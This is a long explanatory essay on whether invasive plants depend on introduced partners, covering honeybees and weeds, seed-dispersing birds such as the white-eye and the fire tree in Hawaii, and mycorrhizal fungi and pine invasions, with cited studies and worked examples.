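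The imports and their purpose are well documented, but how badly the clover had been doing is less clear. Stokes, Buckley and Sheppard (2006), in *A modelling approach to estimate the effect of exotic pollinators*, write that it failed to set seed before the bumblebees came. Goulson and Derwent (2004), in *Synergistic interactions between an exotic honeybee and an exotic weed*, say only that a lack of pollinators severely limited its seed (and give the scientific name of white clover by mistake). Both papers rely on the same account from 1914, and neither gives a yield from before or after the bumblebees arrived. It is safe to conclude that a lack of bumblebees limited seed production. Farmers could still grow clover by sowing imported seed.

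The legend comes from England, where Darwin suggested in *On the Origin of Species* that cats might determine how much red clover grew in a district, because cats eat mice and mice destroy the nests of the bumblebees that pollinate the clover. Later storytellers added the unmarried women who kept the cats and the sailors who ate beef from clover-fed cattle. Darwin's own links were plausible, but he hadn't measured the chain from cats to clover.

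### Shutting honeybees out of star-thistle

Most introduced plants have flowers that are easier to pollinate than those of figs or red clover, and the honeybee is the pollinator most often suspected of helping them. It now lives on every continent except Antarctica and visits a hundred or more plant species in a typical region. It is easy to show that honeybees visit a weed, but it takes an experiment to show that the weed would set less seed without them.

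Barthell and colleagues (2001), in *Promotion of seed set in yellow star-thistle by honey bees*, ran an exclusion experiment in California at Davis, the Cosumnes River Preserve and Santa Cruz Island (which has since lost its honeybees). They left some flower heads open and enclosed others in mesh bags. Openings of 5 millimetres kept out only the largest bees. Openings of 3 millimetres also kept out honeybees but let in small native bees, and openings of 1 millimetre kept out all bees. Because the 5-millimetre and 3-millimetre bags differed mainly in whether honeybees could get in, comparing them separated the effect of honeybees from the effect of the bag.

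Honeybees were the most common visitors at all three places, and shutting them out reduced seed set at each. The drop was smaller on the island because many native bees went through the mesh. *Seed Set in a Non-Native, Self-Compatible Thistle on Santa Cruz Island* (Barthell, Thorp and colleagues, 2005) reports that, without any bees, flower heads on the island never set more than 5 per cent of their seed in 1993. Heads on the mainland did somewhat better. The 2001 study also found that plants weren't diverting resources from bagged heads to open ones, which would have exaggerated the honeybees' effect.

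The following year, the island team compared star-thistle with a native gumplant. Honeybees outnumbered native bees by at least 30 to 1 on the thistle, while native bees outnumbered honeybees by at least 46 to 1 on the gumplant. Excluding honeybees significantly affected the weight of the thistle's seed heads but not the gumplant's. Honeybees were therefore helping the introduced plant much more than its native neighbour.

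Star-thistle therefore produces fewer seeds when it lacks honeybees, though native bees can do some of the pollinating. Nobody counted the plants that grew from the extra seeds, so these experiments don't show that honeybees increased the number of thistles.

### Lantana and tree lupin in Australia

Lantana, a thorny shrub from Central and South America, covers about 40,000 square kilometres of Australia. Goulson and Derwent first tested whether it needs pollinators. They grew plants from Queensland seed in an English glasshouse and bagged the flower clusters before the flowers opened. Without pollination, 1.05 per cent of the flowers set fruit. Pollen from the same plant raised this to 2.24 per cent, which wasn't a significant increase, and pollen from another plant raised it to 8.14 per cent.

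They then let single honeybees that had already fed on one lantana visit five clusters on another. Fruit set was 10.8 per cent, compared with 1.77 per cent on a neighbouring branch that no bee had visited. These figures are low because only a few flowers in a cluster are open at any one time. In the wild, insects return over several days.

In Queensland, Goulson and Derwent counted insects on lantana at 63 sites along a route of about 2,000 kilometres, and recorded how many flowers had set fruit. They travelled the route in both directions, stopping at different parks each way, to avoid confusing the effects of latitude and season. Honeybees made 62.9 per cent of the visits, butterflies 30.5 per cent and native bees 4 per cent. Fruit set was higher at sites with more honeybees and at sites with more butterflies. Honeybees were the only visitors seen at 18 sites, including the five with the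 highest fruit set.

The field survey is weaker evidence than the glasshouse trials, because the fruits came from flowers that had opened weeks before anybody counted the insects, and sites that suit bees may also suit lantana. But its results fit well with the trials, which had already shown that a honeybee can pollinate the plant. Lantana sets little fruit without insects. In southern Queensland, honeybees do most of the pollination, while butterflies probably do more of it in the north.

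Small populations of lantana set more fruit than large ones, about 16 per cent compared with 11 or 12. If pollinators were neglecting small patches, which would create an Allee threshold, small populations should set less. Honeybees reached Australia in 1826, before lantana had naturalised, so the shrub's history there can't show whether it would have invaded without them. Goulson and Derwent acknowledged that nobody knew whether seed supply limited lantana's population growth, although they thought more seed would probably make the plant more invasive. They proposed removing hives near infestations to find out.

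Tree lupin, an invasive shrub from California, is pollinated in Tasmania mainly by two introduced bees. Only a strong insect can open its flowers. Honeybees were already in Tasmania when a European bumblebee, *Bombus terrestris*, appeared there in 1992. Stout, Kells and Goulson (2002), in *Pollination of the invasive exotic shrub Lupinus arboreus (Fabaceae) by introduced bees*, found that native pollinators rarely visited the flowers. Where either introduced bee visited more often, more flowers set seed and more ovules in each flower were fertilised.

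Stout and colleagues concluded that the bumblebee's spread might not change the lupin's seed production, because honeybees were already pollinating it. Reviewers have claimed more than the study supports. Goulson's review cites it for a dramatic increase in seed set where bumblebees had arrived, and Stokes and colleagues also cite it for an increase.

Later counts support the cautious version. Goulson and Rotheray (2012), in *Population dynamics of the invasive weed Lupinus arboreus in Tasmania*, found that the number of lupins rose by 76 per cent between 1999 and 2010 despite weed control, but found no clear evidence that the bumblebee's arrival had contributed. The lupin probably needs one of the two introduced bees, and the second adds little where the first is common. At most, the bumblebee sped up an invasion that was already under way.

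Large lupin populations tended to set more seed than small ones in 2010, the opposite of the pattern in lantana. By then, 43 per cent of the lupin populations found in 1999 had died out, and inland populations, which were usually smaller, were at greater risk. Poor pollination could be one reason, but small populations are also more vulnerable to weeding, fire and chance events.

### Broom, and why more seed need not mean more plants

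Scotch broom's flower stays shut until a heavy enough insect lands on it. The petals then spring open and dust the insect with pollen, so ecologists can measure visits by counting opened flowers. Broom doesn't spread by shoots or runners, so without insect visits it would produce almost no new plants.

In the 1996 thesis *Ecological factors affecting rates of spread in Cytisus scoparius*, Ingrid Parker followed four populations of broom in western Washington for three years. Insects had opened an average of 3 to 30 per cent of the flowers, depending on the population, and broom in cities got more visits than broom on prairies. Adding pollen by hand raised fruit set in every population, by averages ranging from 280 to 2,620 per cent, and the plants did not produce less later as a result. Other researchers summarised the pollination work, which Parker published in 1997, as showing strong pollen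 limitation at some sites but not others, depending on the local bees. However, the thesis suggests that pollen was short in every population, but much shorter in some.

The broom that received the fewest visits was spreading fastest. Parker tracked marked plants in six populations and found that the prairie populations grew faster than the urban ones. Something other than pollen, such as seedling survival, must have more than made up for the missing visits.

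A plant can be short of pollen, and so produce fewer seeds, without leaving fewer offspring. Suppose a field has 100 gaps, each with room for one adult broom plant, and viable seeds fall into the gaps at random. Ten seeds will fill about 10 gaps and 20 seeds about 18, so doubling the seed nearly doubles the number of plants. But 200 seeds will fill about 87 gaps and 400 about 98, so doubling the seed adds only about an eighth more plants. Ecologists call a population seed-limited when seeds are scarce, and site-limited when most of the gaps are already filled. Established broom tends to be site-limited, because large stores of seed build up in the soil beneath it.

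Stokes and colleagues used measurements from Australian broom to estimate the effect of a better pollinator. In a model of young populations with plenty of open ground, the broom population multiplied by 2.204 each year. With 10 per cent more seed, the figure rose to 2.241. At that rate, a population would need about 9.8 years to reach the size it would otherwise reach in ten, so the extra pollination would speed growth only slightly. In a second model, where plants competed for space, 25 or 50 per cent more seed hardly changed the final share of ground that broom occupied. Even early in an invasion, the sites near existing plants filled quickly.

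These increases in seed are modest compared with the effect pollination can have in the field. At Barrington Tops in New South Wales, 84 per cent of broom flowers set fruit after one honeybee visit, compared with 35 per cent of flowers left open to any insect. An additional pollinator that closed this gap would more than double fruit set. Stokes and colleagues therefore allow that the effect could be larger where broom is advancing into empty ground, and where new sites cannot fill until seeds reach them.

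New Zealand provides some evidence on that side. *Honeybees (Apis mellifera) on public conservation lands* (Beard 2015), a risk analysis for the country's Department of Conservation, cites work by Quentin Paynter and colleagues. They concluded that honeybees were still driving broom's invasion there, even though a beetle was eating the seeds and a parasitic mite had killed many of the bees. Broom therefore needs some kind of heavy bee to invade, but the lack of any particular species only limits how much seed it produces and sometimes how many plants grow.

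### The dispute over honeybees and weeds

In 1995, Butz Huryn and Moller reviewed the worst weeds in New Zealand's protected areas and concluded that honeybees "probably do not contribute substantially to weed problems". They accepted that honeybees pollinate some weeds, but argued that many weeds are pollinated by wind, fertilise themselves or spread without seed, and that others have different pollinators. Butz Huryn added in 1997 that showing an increase in seed isn't enough to show an increase in weeds.

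Goulson found the conclusion hard to accept and went back to Butz Huryn and Moller's list of 33 weeds. Nine don't need insects. Sixteen need pollinating and are visited by honeybees, including Darwin's barberry, which depends on them almost entirely. Butz Huryn and Moller had classed the pollination of the other eight as unknown, but Goulson said that two of these, tree lupin and broom, rely on bumblebees. A third, gorse, probably depends on honeybees, and it set far less seed on the Chatham Islands, which had neither kind of bee. At least four major weeds in New Zealand therefore depended mainly on introduced bees.

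This corrects the list without overturning the original conclusion. Only two of the four, barberry and gorse, depend mainly on honeybees, and a weed that honeybees visit may get enough pollen from other insects. Goulson also conceded Butz Huryn's point about seed and weed numbers, and wrote that nobody had done a long-term study of weed populations with and without introduced bees. In a 1997 review, Butz Huryn drew the broader conclusion that honeybees had few or no effects on the native systems they live in. Barthell and colleagues noted in 2005 that later experiments had produced conflicting results, which led some researchers to call that conclusion premature.

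By 2015 the question had become practical for New Zealand, where the number of hives on public conservation land had risen from about 2,000 in 1996 to nearly 15,000. Beard found unequivocal evidence that honeybees help some weeds reproduce, but repeated that more seed doesn't automatically lead to more weeds. Native bees also visit many introduced flowers, so it is harder to tell how much of the seed is due to honeybees. Butz Huryn and Moller were probably right about most weeds, but their general conclusion is a poor guide for barberry or gorse, so a beekeeper choosing where to put hives needs to know which weeds grow nearby.

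### Plants that fertilise themselves

A plant that can pollinate itself needs neither a pollinator nor a mate, so a single seed can start a population. In 1965, the botanist Herbert Baker proposed that weeds able to pollinate themselves should be better invaders.

A self-compatible plant can make seed with its own pollen, but the pollen still has to reach the right part of the flower. Some self-compatible plants move it there themselves, and others need a visitor such as a bee. *Honeybees facilitate the invasion of Phyla canescens (Verbenaceae)* found that *Phyla canescens*, a creeping South American weed in Australia, is self-compatible but doesn't pollinate itself, and that honeybees were its main pollinators. A lone plant of this species can therefore found a population only where there are bees.

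Tocalote, a close relative of yellow star-thistle, can set seed without bees. Barthell and colleagues repeated their mesh-bag experiment on 15 tocalote plants at each of two places on Santa Cruz Island. Seed set was high under every treatment, and keeping out all bees made no significant difference. This also makes the star-thistle findings more convincing, because if the bags themselves had reduced seed set, for example by shading the flowers, they should have reduced it in tocalote too.

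Tocalote therefore does not need pollinators. However, another study, by Gerlach and Rice, found that extra pollen increased its seed set, so bees may still help where they are plentiful.

Baker's idea fits these two plants better on the islands than on the mainland. Tocalote grows on all of California's Channel Islands, while conspicuous stands of star-thistle occur on only two, both with a history of honeybees. On the mainland, star-thistle has spread faster than tocalote, even though it needs a mate and an insect to reproduce. Barthell and colleagues suggest that it was lucky to arrive in a region where honeybees were about to become abundant. It also keeps flowering into the dry summer, when most of its neighbours have stopped growing and are taking up little water.

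## Introduced birds and mammals that carry seeds

A plant can produce plenty of seeds and still not spread if they all fall beneath it. Many invasive trees and shrubs bear fleshy fruit, and the birds and mammals that eat it drop the seeds elsewhere. In several well-known invasions, people had introduced these animals as well as the plants.

### What a carrier does for a plant

An animal that carries off a seed moves it away from the deep shade and crowded seedlings under the parent plant. The animal may also leave the seed in a better place than a random spot. Birds often fly from a fruiting tree to a perch, so seeds collect under other trees, where the ground is cooler and damper than in the open.

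Carriers also start new patches, which can speed up an invasion even if few seeds travel far. Suppose a shrub covers one hectare in a single round stand whose edge moves outwards by one metre a year. The stand would gain about 360 square metres in the next year. If the same hectare were divided into 100 equal round stands, they would gain about 3,860 square metres in total, nearly 11 times as much, because small stands have more edge for their area. The advantage fades as the stands grow and merge.

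How far a seed travels depends on how long an animal carries it and where the animal goes meanwhile. Thibault and colleagues (2018) studied the red-vented bulbul, an Asian bird introduced to New Caledonia. Seeds of four kinds of fruit took a median of 15 to 41 minutes to pass through the birds. Radio-tracking suggested the birds would typically carry them 77 to 92 metres in that time. Passing through a bulbul improved the germination of Brazilian pepper, an invasive shrub, but reduced that of a shrub found only in New Caledonia.

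Some animals eat a lot of fruit but spread few living seeds. In the Mariana Islands, the white-throated ground dove destroys nearly all the seeds it eats, according to *The total dispersal kernel*. *Novel plant–frugivore network on Mauritius is unlikely to compensate for the extinction of seed dispersers* reports that pigs destroy 86 per cent of seeds and black rats about 65 per cent.

### Why one missing animal rarely matters

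Pollen has to reach another flower of the same species, but a seed only has to reach a spot where it can grow. Most plants with fleshy fruits can therefore use any animal that swallows the seed or carries it off without crushing it. Many of these animals don't depend on fruit. The main seed carriers in the forests of Oahu, in Hawaii, get only about 10 to 30 per cent of their diet from fruit, according to *Ecomorphological relationships and invasion history of non-native terrestrial bird species on O‘ahu*. These birds can be common before a new fruiting plant arrives.

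On Guam, by contrast, nearly all the seed carriers are gone because the introduced brown tree snake wiped out most of the native birds. *Natural Experiment Demonstrates That Bird Loss Leads to Cessation of Dispersal* found that native seeds had stopped moving from intact forest into degraded forest, and that no introduced animal had fully taken over the birds' role. An introduced tree with similar fruit would presumably have the same difficulty spreading.

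### The fire tree in Hawaii

The fire tree (*Morella faya*, formerly *Myrica faya*) is a small evergreen from the Azores, Madeira and the Canary Islands. Portuguese immigrants brought it to Hawaii in the late 1800s, and foresters planted it widely in the 1920s and 1930s. In Hawaii Volcanoes National Park, it covered 609 hectares in 1977 and 12,200 in 1985. It depends on *Frankia* bacteria for nitrogen, but even small seedlings in Hawaii had them.

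Vitousek and Walker (1989), in *Biological Invasion by Myrica Faya in Hawai'i*, trapped fire tree seeds for two years in forest that a 1959 eruption had thinned. They set traps in the open and under ʻōhiʻa, the dominant native tree. Traps under living ʻōhiʻa caught 60 seeds per square metre a year at a heavily invaded site and 6 at a newly invaded one, while traps in the open caught none. Almost all the seeds had lost their pulp, presumably inside birds.

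Birds moved only a small share of the fire tree seeds, but carried them to places where they were much more likely to grow. On one hectare with 21 adult fire trees, about 4.6 million seeds a year fell beneath the parents, while birds carried about 24,000 to ʻōhiʻa trees. Yet researchers found 313 first-year seedlings under ʻōhiʻa and only 195 under fire trees. A seed carried by a bird was about 300 times as likely to produce a seedling as one that fell beneath its parent.

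The ground beneath the perches was part of the reason, and few seeds would have grown in the open even if birds had scattered them evenly. When the researchers sowed seeds themselves, 4 to 5 per cent germinated under ʻōhiʻa where there was no leaf litter, compared with about 0.1 per cent or less in the open. Shading the open ground with cloth didn't help, so temperature alone doesn't explain the difference.

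Most of the seeds didn't go far. Along a road through drier forest, traps more than half a kilometre ahead of the invasion caught none. Other researchers, however, have recorded occasional dispersal up to 5 kilometres ahead.

Woodward, Vitousek and colleagues (1990), in *Use of the Exotic Tree Myrica faya by Native and Exotic Birds*, studied which birds spread fire tree seeds. They watched fire trees at six sites for 986.5 tree-hours (a tree-hour is one tree watched for an hour) and recorded 1,965 visits. Japanese white-eyes, small introduced birds that also eat insects and nectar, made 80 per cent of the visits. The team also netted 47 white-eyes, 17 of which passed fire tree seeds, and nine other birds, none of which did. Of 60 seeds from white-eye droppings, 21 germinated, compared with 27 of 72 seeds taken from the trees and the ground beneath them. The difference could be due to chance,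 so the birds seem to help by moving the seeds rather than by making them more likely to germinate.

An earlier study, *Role of Alien and Native Birds in the Dissemination of Firetree* (LaRosa, Smith and Gardner, 1985), reported instead that white-eyes fed on the fruit but rarely swallowed the seed. It identified the main carriers as the introduced house finch and the ʻōmaʻo, a native thrush. The seeds in the droppings show that wild white-eyes often swallow them, but the ʻōmaʻo may still be an important carrier where it is common.

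Vitousek and Walker doubted that the native birds remaining in the area could have spread the fire tree on their own. Woodward and colleagues saw native birds eat only two of its fruits in six months, both taken by ʻōmaʻo. Their figures imply that white-eyes ate about 76 fruits at the five sites away from houses.

A rough calculation suggests that even this little help might have been enough for the trees to spread. Vitousek and Walker estimated that the seeds birds carried from those 21 trees in one year would eventually produce 152 mature trees. If native birds carried one-fortieth as many seeds and nothing else changed, those seeds would produce about 4. At that rate, the 21 trees would replace themselves after five or six years of fruiting. Two fruits are far too few for a reliable estimate, but the calculation shows that a very fruitful tree can spread, though much more slowly, when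 birds carry few of its seeds.

The ʻōmaʻo lives only on Hawaii Island, while the fire tree is established on five of the six largest islands. According to *Potential disruption of seed dispersal*, all of Hawaii's crows and three of its five native thrushes are extinct in the wild, and people have introduced about 58 species of bird. The white-eye may therefore be carrying seeds that native birds would have carried a few centuries ago.

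Feral pigs eat the fruit too. Lutzow-Felling, Gardner and colleagues (1995), in *Myrica faya*, describe pigs as likely long-distance carriers that also disturb the soil in ways that help seedlings establish. The fruit gives the pigs a dependable food supply. The evidence that pigs spread the seeds is much weaker than the evidence for white-eyes. It comes largely from what pigs eat and how they behave, and the Mauritian figures are a reason for caution, since pigs there destroy most of the seeds they handle.

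### What the birds of Oahu carry

All of Oahu's native fruit-eating birds are extinct, so the island is a good place to see what introduced birds do with almost no native competition. Science in the Classroom's *Hawaiʻi Gets Hit by New Birds on the Block* is an annotated version of a 2019 paper by Vizentin-Bugoni and colleagues. They collected 3,278 droppings from 21 bird species at seven sites over three years and found 109,424 viable seeds. They counted one dispersal event each time a dropping contained viable seeds of a plant, for a total of 1,792.

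The network of birds and the plants they carried included 15 bird species, 13 of them introduced, and 44 plant species, 29 of them introduced. Native birds accounted for only 4 of the 1,792 events, and none of those involved a native plant. The introduced birds are therefore the only animals the researchers found carrying native seeds, but introduced plants accounted for 93.3 per cent of all events.

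The partnerships were also flexible. On average, two sites shared only 43 per cent of their bird-plant pairings. Nearly half of the difference arose because a bird and a plant that lived at both sites interacted at only one. Vizentin-Bugoni and colleagues simulated the loss of species and found that the Oahu networks were about as robust as 42 networks from other parts of the world. This makes it unlikely that many of the island's invaders depend on one particular bird.

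Droppings show which seeds birds carry, but not which of those seeds grow or whether a plant would stop spreading without the birds. Which seeds birds carry may also depend heavily on which plants are fruiting nearby. *Introduced birds incompletely replace seed dispersal by a native frugivore* found that on Hawaii Island, more than 90 per cent of the seeds in introduced birds' droppings came from two common native plants. Only the introduced birds, not the native ʻōmaʻo, carried seeds of an introduced plant. Introduced birds don't always favour introduced plants, but on Oahu they have plenty of introduced plants to eat.

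### Réunion, Australia and the Cape

Mandon-Dalger, Clergeau and colleagues (2004) studied the introduced red-whiskered bulbul and four invasive plants, including lantana and Brazilian pepper, on La Réunion, an island in the Indian Ocean (*Relationships between alien plants and an alien bird species on Reunion Island*). The bird eats mostly fruit, very often from the main invasive plants. Seeds of three of the four plants germinated better after the pulp had been removed than inside the whole fruit, so a bulbul can help these plants even if it drops the seeds close by. Seeds of the fourth, the fire tree, germinated about equally well with or without a bird.

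The plants seem to help the bulbul too. Mandon-Dalger and colleagues found more bulbuls at sites where the introduced shrub *Clidemia hirta* fruited all year than at sites where Brazilian pepper fruited only in season. If the fruit is the reason, the birds and plants increase each other's numbers. But the sites may have differed in other ways, and bird counts don't measure how much further the plants have spread.

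Native animals could probably carry some of the introduced plants' seeds. La Réunion has a native bulbul that eats fruit, and native fruit bats have begun to return after a long absence. Encyclopédie de l'environnement's *What can be done to restore dispersal?* reports that some conservationists worry the bats will spread introduced plants, but predicts that the benefits to native plants will outweigh this. The introduced bulbul may just be more common around the weeds than the native animals are, in which case it speeds up the weeds' spread but isn't required for it.

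The case that invasive plants strictly need introduced animals to spread their seeds is weaker still in Australia, where many native fruit-eaters, including silvereyes, currawongs and emus, take some of the same fruits as introduced European blackbirds and foxes. Settlers brought blackbirds and foxes to Australia in the nineteenth century, and both eat blackberries and other weedy fruits and pass living seeds. The blackbird probably makes the most difference in gardens and farmland, where it is abundant. The fox is larger and roams more widely, so it can carry seeds further and may matter most for starting distant patches.

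The stone pine in South Africa may depend more heavily on an introduced animal. Most invasive pines have light, winged seeds, but the stone pine's seeds are heavy and their wings are almost useless. The North American grey squirrel, which people brought to the Cape around 1900, carries the seeds off and buries some of them. Native rodents might move some seeds too, but they help the tree only if they leave some uneaten. The stone pine may therefore spread only as far as the squirrel carries its seeds. The squirrel lives mainly where people have planted oaks and pines, so it is poorly placed to carry seeds far into native vegetation.

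### Plentiful birds and no invasion

Seed carriers don't guarantee that a plant will spread. Around Montpellier, in southern France, 19 introduced shrubs with fleshy fruit failed to invade even though fruit-eating birds were plentiful. Something else must have held them back, such as summer drought, competition or too few suitable places for seedlings. This is a reason to check whether seeds were moving before attributing other failures to a lack of birds.

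Some cockatoos in Australia tear open Monterey pine cones to eat the seeds and sometimes carry cones away, dropping seeds as they feed. The pines don't need cockatoos to invade, because wind also spreads their seeds, but the birds can take seeds to places where the wind seldom would.

Introduced birds can also add new ways of dispersing seeds without replacing the old ones. *Multi-layer networks reveal changes in plant-bird interactions driven by invasive species* (2025) compared seed dispersal before and after parakeets invaded an area. Resident birds still had the strongest beneficial links with plants. The parakeets mainly added transport in the beak or on the body, both of which had been rare. Transport on the body rose from a single case among 5,833 dispersed fruits to 2 per cent. Introduced plants increased from 52 to 62 per cent of the plant species in the network, but that change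 could be due to chance.

None of these studies removed an introduced carrier and measured whether the plant kept spreading, so they can't show how much the invasions depended on it. The evidence still mostly suggests that introduced carriers speed up invasions that could happen without them, because native animals take many of the same fruits and even a small share of a large seed crop can start new patches. An introduced carrier is most likely to be necessary on islands such as Oahu, where the native fruit-eaters are gone. Even there, a plant can usually use several introduced birds, so removing one would probably not stop its spread.

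## How often a missing partner stops an invasion, and whether removing one works

Ecologists need broad reviews or comparisons of thousands of species to learn how often a missing partner stops an invasion. Famous examples such as figs and pines can't show this, since they became well known because their missing partners mattered. Few ecologists write up a weed that found everything it needed on arrival, although most weeds probably do.

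Richardson and colleagues reviewed the evidence in 2000 and reached a different conclusion for each kind of partner. Later work has mostly added to those conclusions rather than overturned them.

| Partner | Verdict in 2000 | Later evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Pollinators | Rarely a barrier, except for figs and orchids | Plants that can fertilise themselves naturalise more often |
| Seed-carrying animals | Rarely a barrier | Still little sign of one, except where native fruit-eaters have died out |
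| Arbuscular fungi | Rarely a barrier, except perhaps on remote islands | Plants that use them are scarcer in native island floras, but not in naturalised ones |
| Ectomycorrhizal fungi | A major barrier for many trees, notably pines | A lower barrier now that pine fungi are widespread |
| Nitrogen-fixing bacteria | Hardly studied, though many suitable bacteria are widespread | Legumes that need them have reached fewer new regions |

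The conclusion about bacteria has changed most, because legumes that partner with rhizobia turned out to have reached only about half as many new regions as legumes that don't. The conclusion about pollinators may also be a little too strong. Razanajatovo, Maurel and colleagues (2016), in *Plants capable of selfing are more likely to become naturalized*, found an advantage for plants that don't need pollen from a neighbour. But such plants can also reproduce without a mate, so their success doesn't show how many other plants fail for lack of pollinators.

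### Why arbuscular fungi seldom hold plants back

Arbuscular fungi exchange phosphorus for sugar in tiny tree-like structures inside root cells. Most land plants have these fungi, so an introduced plant that needs them usually germinates near plants whose fungal hyphae can reach its roots.

The fungi are also unselective. *Facultative mycorrhizal associations promote plant naturalization worldwide* (Pyšek, Guo and colleagues, 2019) cites surveys showing that many arbuscular fungi are widespread, some almost worldwide, and that introduced plants mostly partner with these generalists. In an invented example, a patch of soil contains ten species of fungus. If each has a 30 per cent chance of suiting a new plant, the plant has a 97 per cent chance of finding at least one partner. If each has a 1 per cent chance, as might be true of local ectomycorrhizal fungi and a pine, the plant's chance falls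 to about 10 per cent.

Remote islands are different because arbuscular fungi spread poorly over long distances and can't establish without a host plant. Delavaux (2025), in *On the role of mutualisms in plant biogeography*, calls the resulting barrier a mutualist filter. Delavaux's 2019 global comparison used 1.4 million plant records from 1,103 regions. Mycorrhizal species made up a smaller share of native plants on islands than on mainlands, and the share fell with distance from the mainland. Among naturalised plants, mycorrhizal species made up a larger share on islands than on mainlands. People had probably brought the fungi to the islands in the soil around crops and garden plants.

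The researchers didn't know the fungal habits of most species in the comparison, so they assigned habits according to the proportions in each plant family. Any other trait that differs between families, such as how far seeds travel, could therefore produce some of the same pattern.

*Mycorrhizal types influence island biogeography of plants* separated the kinds of fungus and found that plants with arbuscular fungi faced the strongest filter. In naturalised floras, however, their share relative to non-mycorrhizal plants was about 10 per cent higher on islands than on mainlands. In *Symbionts as Filters of Plant Colonization of Islands*, Duchicela, Bever and Schultz (2020) studied the Galápagos, which Richardson and colleagues had suggested was an exception. They compared one island's flora with mainland Ecuador's and tested how strongly island plants responded to fungi. Delavaux cites their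 experiments as evidence that introduced plants on islands tend to depend on fungi more than native ones do. A shortage of arbuscular fungi may therefore have shaped the native flora of such islands without protecting the islands from modern introductions.

Arbuscular plants face the strongest barrier when they colonise islands naturally, but ectomycorrhizal trees such as pines have had more trouble when people moved them. This is because people usually take arbuscular plants to places where crops and gardens already support the fungi, while they often took pines as seed to places with no suitable fungi.

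Arbuscular fungi can also become scarce on mainlands when people disturb the soil. In badly degraded prairie, their loss hinders the return of native plants that depend on them. The shortage may help invaders that can manage without the fungi.

### Plants that can do without a fungus

If missing fungi often stopped invasions, plants that can live with or without them should do best abroad. Pyšek and colleagues tested this using records of naturalised plants from 843 regions. Their data covered the fungal associations of 3,211 species that had naturalised somewhere and 4,200 that had not.

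Facultative species, which botanists have found both with and without mycorrhizal fungi, had naturalised in 43.1 regions on average, compared with 26.5 for obligate species and 23.8 for non-mycorrhizal ones. The medians were 17, 8 and 8, so a minority of very widespread plants raised all three averages. Facultative species were also the most likely to have naturalised at all.

Non-mycorrhizal plants scored lower than facultative ones and no better than obligate ones, even though a plant that never uses fungi can't fail for lack of them. Most obligate species that people introduce must therefore find a fungus often enough that their dependence isn't a serious handicap.

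The result for ectomycorrhizal plants is less clear. Pyšek and colleagues write in their summary that these plants were more likely to naturalise than non-mycorrhizal ones, but in their main analysis ectomycorrhizal perennials were less likely to do so. Those that had naturalised occupied 14.4 regions on average, compared with 32.9 for arbuscular plants.

The facultative advantage could also be partly an artefact of how often botanists examine each species. Suppose one root sample in five lacks fungi, whatever the species. Two samples would have a 32 per cent chance of including one with fungi and one without, which would make the species look facultative. With ten samples, the chance would be 89 per cent. Botanists probably examine widespread plants more often, so they would look facultative more often even if flexibility gave them no advantage.

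Moyano, Dickie and colleagues (2020), in *Patterns of plant naturalization*, found that facultative mycorrhizal plants native to Eurasia were also more likely to succeed abroad. However, Cazzaniga, Lauber and colleagues (2026), in *Mycorrhizal strategy of non-native plants varies with biome and disturbance*, found that facultative species consistently made up a smaller share of non-native plants than of natives. They compared the non-natives with the natives growing beside them in 440,788 vegetation plots, small areas in which botanists had listed every plant species.

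Cazzaniga and colleagues say this refutes the idea that flexibility helps plants establish. That goes too far, because the two studies measured different things. Facultative plants can occupy more regions than other naturalised plants and still make up a smaller share of a meadow's non-native plants than of its native plants. But the newer result means that flexibility is a poor general guide to which introduced plants will succeed locally.

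Across the plots worldwide, non-native plants were more likely than natives to be mycorrhizal, but in most grasslands and dry regions they were less likely to be. In tropical grasslands, 17.8 per cent of non-native species were non-mycorrhizal, compared with 9.0 per cent of natives. Disturbance such as fire and logging generally favoured non-mycorrhizal non-natives, perhaps because it damages the fungi. Towns and roads more often favoured mycorrhizal ones, perhaps because people spread fungi with crops and garden plants. These are correlations, and the researchers had to infer many species' mycorrhizal status from related species.

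The pines that depend most on fungi are the more invasive ones, contrary to the long-standing idea that good invaders should need partners less. In *Highly invasive tree species are more dependent on mutualisms*, Moyano, Rodriguez Cabal and Nuñez (2020) found that small-seeded pines, which are the most invasive, relied more on ectomycorrhizal fungi than large-seeded pines did. A small seed carries little food for the seedling, but a tree can make more of them and they can travel further. A strong need for fungi therefore holds a pine back only where the fungi are missing, and the most dependent species may spread fastest where the fungi are common.

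### Failures that nobody recorded

None of these comparisons shows how many plants failed to invade because they lacked a partner. In a 2013 paper on failed invasions, Rafael Zenni and Martin Nuñez argued that ecologists often report failures only as anecdotes or ignore them. They found several recurring explanations for failure, including too few introduced plants, an unsuitable climate, resistance from resident species, genetic problems and missing partners.

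Even a complete list of failed introductions doesn't show why each plant failed. In Scotland, 747 of 824 introduced plants had not naturalised, and the list would look the same whether missing partners had stopped one in ten of those (about 75 species) or one in a hundred (about seven).

The gaps in the record could bias estimates in either direction. Ecologists miss some failures caused by missing partners, because a gardener whose seedlings die may blame the frost and never learn that the soil lacked a fungus. But a tree that suddenly spreads after its wasp arrives attracts more attention than a plant that fails because of the cold, which makes missing partners look more important than they are.

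Many failures also have more than one cause. A pine on a site that is too dry and has no fungi will die even if somebody adds the fungi. A better estimate would start from forestry trials and botanical gardens, which often keep records of everything they planted. Researchers could then give a random sample of the failed species the partners they lacked and see how many succeeded. Until someone does this, the evidence is enough to rank partners by how often their absence matters, but not to estimate what percentage of introductions fail because a partner is missing.

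### What plants gain by leaving their enemies

A plant introduced without its partners has usually also left behind some of the insects and diseases that harm it. Ecologists call the resulting benefit enemy release. Charles Mitchell and Alison Power reported in 2003 that 473 European plants naturalised in the United States had, on average, 84 per cent fewer species of disease-causing fungus there than in Europe.

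UNSW's *Missing home* (2022), an account of work by the ecologist Angela Moles and colleagues, describes the missed mutualist hypothesis, which proposes the opposite effect, that losing partners makes it harder for introduced species to colonise new places. Moles also suggests that a plant that adapts to living without partners could put the energy it saves into competing. For example, a plant that stops making scent and nectar might grow broader leaves. This could help only if the plant can already reproduce without pollinators.

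Whether an introduced plant spreads depends on how much it gains by escaping its enemies and how much it loses by lacking a partner. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each plant leaves an average of one successor at home and would leave three without its enemies. If lacking a partner cuts that number by four-fifths, each plant leaves 3 × 0.2 = 0.6 successors and the population dies out. If it cuts the number by half, each plant leaves 1.5 and the population spreads. If the partner later arrives without the enemies, each plant leaves three and the population spreads much faster.

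A plant can therefore invade despite missing a partner that it badly needed at home. This is another reason why counting successful invaders can't show how much partners matter. It also makes soil experiments harder to interpret, because soil from a plant's native range may contain both its partners and its diseases. If a plant grows no better in that soil, the partners may still have helped it while the diseases harmed it.

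### Keeping a partner out

Acting before the partner arrives costs the least. To take partners into account, as Richardson and colleagues recommended, authorities screening a new plant would need to find out whether it can reproduce and grow without a partner, how many species could be its partner, and whether any of them already live in the region.

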